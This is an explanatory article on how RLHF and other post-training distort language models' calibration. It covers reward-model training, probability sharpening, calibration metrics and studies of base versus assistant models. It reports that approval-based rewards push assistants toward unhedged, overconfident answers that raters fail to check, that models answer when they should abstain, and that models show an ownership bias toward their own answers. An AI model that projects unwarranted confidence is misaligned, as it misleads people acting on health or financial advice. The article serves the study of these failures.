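# Calibration and decision quality of RLHF-trained assistants in consequential choices

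## Training from human feedback, and what calibration means

ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train them on very large collections of text, then in part on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ask these assistants about health, money, law and work, and often act on the answers. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, mostly for quick advice. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that people's uses include diagnosing themselves and understanding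 lab results, and that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

Suppose a woman gets a blood test result on a Friday evening that shows her potassium is slightly above the normal range. Her doctor's office is closed until Monday, so she asks an assistant whether the result can wait. The assistant says it can. To decide what to do, she needs to know how often answers like this one are right. How reliable they need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If they are right 999 times in 1,000, she can probably go to bed, but if they are right 9 times in 10, it is worth calling a night line. The assistant's reply may read exactly the same in both cases.

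She lacks a sign of confidence that she can take at face value. That requires calibration, a match between confidence and accuracy. When an assistant is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Knowing the steps of training on human approval makes it easier to judge whether that training helps or harms calibration.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token of existing text. A base model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be very poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it outputs George W. Bush and then continues through Jeb Bush, John McCain, gambling law and a convention on plant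 varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. This difference comes entirely from post-training, which is all the training done after the base model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gave the first full account of how to build an assistant of this kind, describing how OpenAI made InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Fine-tuning on examples teaches the question-and-answer format, but it is limited because someone has to write each good answer first.

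Judging answers is easier than writing them, so the next step uses comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts the labelers saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training minimises this loss:

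$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer $y_w$. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

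The formula contains no term for truth. A correct answer earns a higher score only so far as labelers noticed that it was correct and preferred it for that reason. This is a practical concern in Ouyang and colleagues' study, where training labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which made the target noisy. When criteria conflicted during training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness. They asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

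In the last step the assistant produces answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the notation that Lambert uses, slightly simplified, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

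where $\pi$ is the assistant under training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's distribution over answers has drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human approval. Push hard enough against any stand-in and the optimiser will find answers that score well for bad reasons. A large $\beta$ keeps the assistant close to where it began; a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

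The method worked very well by its own standard. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, in 85% of comparisons. Training also improved some behaviors that the loss did not explicitly target. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented material 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Nor does approval training necessarily remove every expression of doubt, since Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

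Current practice is more complicated than this recipe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production pipelines rarely run just once, since developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies. Other models now supply some of the comparisons. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on whether an answer passes an automatic check. Some recipes from 2026 train a set of specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then distil them into one. So when a current assistant is overconfident, RLHF may be the cause, but showing that requires a comparison between training stages.

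### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Write $C$ for the confidence attached to an answer. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid C = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so we can only judge whether 80% was the correct confidence for it by looking at similar answers.

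Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time but always expresses 60% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right. Overconfidence means that confidence is higher than accuracy on average.

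Calibration does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. A model that gives 52% confidence to every right answer and 51% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but anyone who took its numbers literally would be badly misled. If the model is well calibrated, the woman with the blood test can judge how much weight to give its answer from its stated confidence. If it also discriminates well, a wrong answer about potassium would probably come with less confidence than a right one.

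### Three places where confidence shows

All of this assumes we have a confidence score to examine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three sources for that score, and results about one often do not apply to another.

At each step, a language model assigns an internal probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities, but researchers can read them when a developer exposes them, or estimate them by asking the model the same question many times.

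Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how confident it is, such as "80%" or "very likely". The remaining source is behaviour, which covers hedges (phrases that signal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but"), requests for more information, and abstention (declining to answer). A user who just asks a question and reads the reply can judge the model's confidence only from its behaviour.

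Several experiments have measured how much the three can disagree. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared assistants' internal probabilities with their stated confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples per question, had a calibration error of 0.140, while its stated percentages had an error of 0.068. Stated confidence was also better calibrated in several other assistants, though less consistently in Llama 2.

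In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because the comparison measures discrimination, and raw probabilities can be miscalibrated but still rank answers usefully. The researchers had first used a separate set of questions to rescale the probabilities and remove the miscalibration, which doesn't affect discrimination.

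The same experiment also tested whether internal confidence affects behaviour. When the researchers added an option not to answer, GPT-4o mostly declined questions on which its internal confidence had been low. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, they extracted the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence cases, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity while it worked. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence, which is good evidence that internal confidence causally affects abstention. But abstention was a poor filter for wrong answers. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. Its rescaled probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time, so a strict cut-off on them should have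 raised accuracy by much more than five points.

Models also fail to abstain more often when the stakes are higher. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, answering is expected to gain points only if the model is more than 91% confident. On a set of very hard questions, under penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% but still answered nearly everything. Its decision to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied in about a quarter of cases. When the researchers made that decision for it by applying the break-even cut-off to its stated confidence, most of the loss disappeared. The score was still slightly negative, below the zero it would have earned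 by never answering, because its stated confidence was too high.

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did abstain more when the prompt told them to abstain below a stated confidence level, although Gemma needed a reworded prompt before it did so. Together, the two experiments suggest that models can follow a threshold they are given but are bad at working one out from the consequences of answering or abstaining. A person asking about a blood test is unlikely to specify a threshold.

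In practice, a user would see an assistant's confidence in how it hedges its answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five open-weight models hedged without being prompted to. Each model answered 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). About 75% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so a reader who relied on tone alone would have missed most of the errors. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. When the question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in a third of cases. In the rest they guessed, and they hedged the wrong guesses hardly more often than wrong answers to complete questions. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have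 reduced hedging, and the models were not the strongest available.

A claim that an assistant "is well calibrated" is therefore incomplete until it names the signal.

### Putting numbers on it

Three measures recur throughout the research. Each requires, for every answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a judgment of whether the answer was right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

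$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers and $n_m$ is the number in group $m$. A perfect score is 0. The score depends on how one groups the answers. For example, suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 50 at 60% confidence and gets 70% right. If these are two separate groups, the ECE is 0.10. If they are one group, the overconfidence in the first 50 cancels the underconfidence in the other 50, and the ECE is 0.

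The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This also makes it attractive as a training reward.

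AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so AUROC stays the same if a model inflates all of them by the same amount.

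Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, for a total of 69. Model B also gets 69 right, but gives every answer at 69% confidence.

Model A is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a gap of 0.15, and on 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, a gap of zero. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 12.6. The 24 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 9.6. Dividing the sum of 22.2 by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.222.

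AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58. Model B has no gap between confidence and accuracy in its single group, but all its pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

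| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Average confidence | 78% | 69% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Model B scores better on ECE and the Brier score, but its confidence levels don't help a user choose which answers to check. Someone with time to verify 40 answers could check Model A's 40 low-confidence ones and find 16 of its 31 errors. With Model B, they would have to pick 40 at random and would find 12 or 13 errors on average. However, Model A is overconfident in the 60 answers left unchecked. A user who believed its stated 90% confidence would expect 6 errors among them, but there are 15.

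The Brier score favours Model B even though it is less informative. *EpiCaR* (2026) points out that the score splits into calibration, resolution (which improves the score when a model sorts answers into groups with different accuracy) and uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right. With 69% accuracy, the uncertainty part is 0.214 for both models. Miscalibration adds 0.0135 to Model A's score, while resolution subtracts only 0.0054. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than a lack of resolution. Relabelling the 90% answers as 75% reduces Model A's ECE to zero and its Brier score to about 0.209, without changing its AUROC. Relabelling cannot help Model B because its confidence does not vary between answers.

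Real systems mostly do better than 0.58. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate among its answers to 5% by withholding the least confident ones also meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. That loss fell to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The exact percentages depend on how the confidences are distributed, but the simulation shows why a good ECE alone should not reassure anyone who has to act on single answers.

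None of these quantities appears in the RLHF objective. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model gives high scores to the kinds of answers that won the comparisons. Experiments are needed to find out how this affects calibration, and internal probabilities and stated confidence need separate answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), for instance, found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that stated confidence bunched at the top of the scale after RLHF. Even if confident-looking answers do earn more approval, we would still need to find out whether people decide worse as they keep using such an assistant, or learn from experience to discount its tone. Neither finding would settle whether the woman with the blood test should treat the reply as one piece of advice or let it decide the matter. Letting it decide is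 delegation, which needs a justification when the stakes are high.

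## What post-training does to a model's probabilities

The effect of post-training on calibration is clearest in a model's internal probabilities, and the best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often options with that probability were right. The two matched closely in the base model but not in the post-trained model, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Accuracy barely changed, however, with the base model averaging 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0% on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams.

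Nobody had trained the base model to be calibrated, so its good match between confidence and accuracy needs an explanation.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A base model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, so the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

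In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that training on enormous amounts of text should find the easy ways to reduce a model's loss, so a finished base model should have few of them left. Correcting overconfidence is one example. Suppose that on some group of questions with two possible answers, a model puts 70% on its favourite, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696. If it put 60% on the favourite instead, the loss would be 0.673. The model needs no new knowledge about the questions to make this improvement, because it only has to lower the favourite's probability a little whenever that probability is 70%.

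Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss can't be lowered by changing the probability of its most likely answer by an amount that depends only on that probability. The argument also assumes that training finds all the easy adjustments. This is plausible, since developers watch the loss closely and stop training before it starts to rise on new text, but the evidence is mainly experimental.

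Most answers are longer than one token, which complicates the measurement. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define semantic calibration. They ask the model the same question 50 times, group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is semantically calibrated, the largest group's answer is right for 70% of the questions on which the model has 70% confidence.

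A model has to start adjusting at the first token to lower its share of Paris answers from 70% to 60%, before the wording of its answer is fixed. It can do this only if it can already predict, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give. Base models that answer immediately should therefore be calibrated. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, may break calibration, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a calculation it has not done yet. Reinforcement learning may also break calibration, because it does not minimise the logarithmic loss.

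### Testing the explanation

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and a few others, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical questions and two sets of factual ones. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after chain-of-thought reasoning.

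Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also made calibration much worse, but in base models it caused underconfidence. On competition-style mathematics, the base version of Qwen3 14B had a calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) of 0.030 when it gave just the answer, 0.024 when it answered in a sentence, and 0.202 when it used chain-of-thought reasoning. The post-trained version had an error of 0.504 when it answered in a sentence.

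Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. As an example of underconfidence, suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right total and the other 20 end in various slips. The most common answer has a 60% share, but on problems like this the most common answer is almost always right, so the model is badly underconfident by the definition above. Yet someone who sees only one attempt has a 60% chance of getting the right total, so 60% is the correct figure for that person.

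To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the spread of final answers the model would give. The add-ons predicted well in the settings where the models were calibrated and badly where the models had reasoned first. This is what the theory predicts, although the test used only one family of models and one set of questions.

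Base models are not calibrated on everything. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where human writing is often wrong. Calibration also depends on the question's format. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even on a set built around misconceptions. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

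### How reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning pursues a different goal, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective given earlier for this has an exact solution. For each prompt $x$, the best possible assistant gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

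Training multiplies each answer's old probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, the price of drifting. The number $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The assistant's behaviour affects only the second term. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

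Comparing two answers removes $Z(x)$ and leaves a rule for the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\Big).$$

Now suppose the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. The base model is perfectly calibrated, giving A 70% and B 30%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Because the model cannot tell the questions apart, the effect of training depends on each answer's average reward, which is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 54.6. The odds rise from 7 to 3 to about 127 to 1, which gives A a probability of 99% even though it is still right for only 70% of the questions.

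| | Probability of A | How often A is right | How often one sampled answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| β = 1 | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| β = 0.4 | 86% | 70% | 65% |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 70% | 70% |

The reward in this example goes only to right answers, so sharpening can happen even if labelers make no mistakes and don't prefer a confident tone. A reward model that scores confident answers higher can add to the problem. Sharpening also makes the assistant right more often. A base model that answers B 30% of the time, in line with its uncertainty, is right in 58% of its replies, while the trained model nearly always gives the better answer and is right in 70%. However, the trained model's probabilities no longer show that 30% of those answers are wrong.

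The formula also explains why base training's guarantee of calibration no longer holds. It multiplies probabilities by an exponential factor, the same operation Nakkiran and colleagues use in their theorem. Training on text stops when no easy adjustment of this form would lower the logarithmic loss. Reinforcement learning then makes such an adjustment to raise the reward. Partly undoing it would lower the loss, so by the theorem the model is no longer calibrated. Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

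Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B at three stages of training: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like RLHF, DPO learns from comparisons between answers and aims at the same optimum, but it needs no separate reward model. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same logarithmic loss as base training, and the version trained only that way stayed fairly well calibrated. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the derivation well, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

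### Six base models and their assistants

Broader comparisons treat post-training as a whole. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They read the probabilities of the four options directly and computed ECE over all four, including the ones the model did not choose.

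| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. The increase in ECE varied widely, and in each family the larger model's ECE rose at most about half as much as the smaller one's.

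The assistants in the table used a chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. People nearly always use assistants with a template. Because the template could have caused the added miscalibration, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the instruction-tuned models without it. On average, post-training alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Most of the added miscalibration therefore comes from changes to the model itself.

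These figures cover all post-training, and the six models were not all post-trained the same way, so the figures do not isolate the effect of RLHF. The GPT-4 plots have the same limitation. The claim that RLHF in particular causes the damage rests on the derivation, on comparisons like the Mistral one, and on experiments that change the reward.

### More confidence in the assistant's own answers

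Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, then asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options both ways, so most of the answers were wrong and many were ones the model would not have chosen.

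The models gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". When the researchers read the probability that the model would call the answer true, the difference was 16 points. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The researchers call this an ownership bias. One would expect the opposite if the models were mainly trying to agree with the user.

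This suggests that users could improve calibration simply by presenting the model's answer as their own before asking how likely it is to be right. The woman with the blood test could open a new conversation, describe the advice as something she had been told, and ask how likely it is to be correct. In the experiment, this framing lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence. It also helped on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, though by less. The researchers did not test it on personal medical advice.

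Presenting the answers as the user's instead of the assistant's reduces overconfidence, but some remains. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the assistant's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Is the uncertainty destroyed or only hidden?

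Post-training could have destroyed a model's information about its own uncertainty, or it could have left that information intact and only distorted its probabilities. If the information is intact, recovering it does not require retraining the model.

The simplest way to try to restore calibration is to change the temperature, $T$, by raising each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which option is most likely. For example, with two options and $T = 2.5$, 99% becomes 86%. Users and developers mostly set the temperature by hand to make text more or less varied, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, but they can also fit it on questions with known answers.

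Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities at first looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them for all three evaluations. The researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

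Newer models have responded in much the same way. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used multiple-choice questions. A temperature fitted on known answers cut ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 16.7% to 2.3% in that of Qwen2.5 14B. A temperature fitted without known answers, using the base model as a guide, cut ECE to 2.9% and 2.4% respectively.

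The sharpening formula helps to explain why a single temperature can correct much of the distortion from training. In the earlier example, training raised A's probability from 70% to 99%, and a temperature of about 5.7 brings it back to 70%. Suppose the same model also answers some questions where its favourite answer is right 55% of the time, and others where it is right 90% of the time. Training raises these probabilities to 77% and to over 99.99%, and the same temperature brings them back to 55% and 86%. The correction is good but not perfect, because training distorts some probabilities more than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this unevenness by predicting a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, this improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

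However, a low ECE after rescaling is weak evidence that the model still has information about which answers are wrong. If an assistant gives every answer 99% confidence and is right 70% of the time, rescaling 99% to 70% could bring its ECE to zero even if it had no such information. The better test is discrimination, which measures whether the assistant gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

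The evidence on that test is mostly encouraging. Kumaran and colleagues' rescaled probabilities for GPT-4o, described earlier, separated right answers from wrong ones well, so post-training had not wiped out the information. But there are signs that some of it is lost. Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B and found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and a measure of how well confidence picks out the more accurate answers.

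Extreme sharpening can also remove differences in confidence between answers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Recalibration brought the average ECE across models below 5% on most benchmarks. But rescaling gives the same new probability to every answer that started at 100%, so it can't separate any wrong answers in that group from the right ones.

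A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer at each one. Luo and colleagues did this for the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When both versions chose the same final answer, their provisional answers were nearly the same throughout, and the assistant was just more confident at the end. When they chose different final answers, their provisional answers diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. In those cases, post-training changed how the model reached its answer, so the base model's confidence is no longer a direct guide to whether the assistant is right.

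For short factual and multiple-choice questions, the results fit better with a model's calibration being mostly hidden and partly lost after post-training than with it being entirely one or the other. The main exceptions are cases where the probabilities have reached their maximum and cases where post-training changed the answer.

Another way to recover the information is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning pushes probability towards the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right, but that a model might still be able to state a sensible probability. On trivia, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for probabilities estimated by repeated sampling. On science exam questions the advantage was small (0.201 against 0.219), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut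 the error to 0.056. Both methods did poorly on questions about misconceptions. Claude 1 was an exception on science questions, where its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities.

Later results make it risky to treat stated confidence as a general remedy for poor calibration. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six assistants for a percentage on each of the four options, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, far worse than for the option probabilities in the table above. Their test is harsher than Tian and colleagues', which scored only the model's best guess, because it also reveals when a model is fairly confident in wrong options. So the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models is better calibrated than their probabilities only for some models and some ways of asking.

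Correcting a model's probabilities leaves the wording of its replies largely unchanged, so the assistant could still sound too sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that, even at the maximum temperature, the models it tested preferred phrases that strengthen a claim to phrases that weaken it.

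## Why rewards based on human approval favour confident-looking answers

An assistant's wording follows what its training rewarded. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the blood test, "Yes, that can wait until Monday." Training could reward this reply if the potassium result really could wait. It could also reward confidence that matches the assistant's record, so that "probably" scores higher when answers of this kind are right four times in five. Training on human approval instead rewards the reply if it looks right to a rater who has never seen her medical history. This is equivalent to rewarding correct answers only if raters can check everything, and neither approval nor correctness directly rewards confidence that matches the assistant's record.

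### Why maximum confidence wins

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right and can state any confidence $c$ from 0 to 1. Write $R_1(c)$ for the reward if the answer is right and $R_0(c)$ for the reward if it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid c] = p\,R_1(c) + (1-p)\,R_0(c).$$

If $R_1$ and $R_0$ both rise with $c$, this average also rises with $c$ for any $p$, so the best policy is always to state $c = 1$.

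The argument requires only that, for any given answer, a little more confidence gets a little more reward. It holds even if raters prefer a hedged truth to a confident error. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive either, since reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring version more likely.

Raters notice some errors, and a confident error may annoy them more than a hedged one. Suppose a confident tone adds one point to an answer's rating when the rater believes the answer and subtracts one point when the rater spots a mistake. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the rater believes every right answer and spots a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones, the expected gain from sounding confident is $1 - 2(1-p)q$. When the rater spots every error, a confident tone raises the expected rating only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. When the rater spots 60% of errors,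 it does so whenever $p$ is above one in six, and when the rater misses at least half, it does so for any answer with some chance of being right.

Harsher penalties help, but less so when raters miss errors. If a noticed error loses nine points and the rater notices every error, a confident answer scores better on average only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the rater misses half the errors, that threshold falls to 80%.

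### A mild dislike of hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared models at different stages of training to find out why assistants tend not to hedge. Base models, and models fine-tuned only on example answers, used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". The RLHF models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

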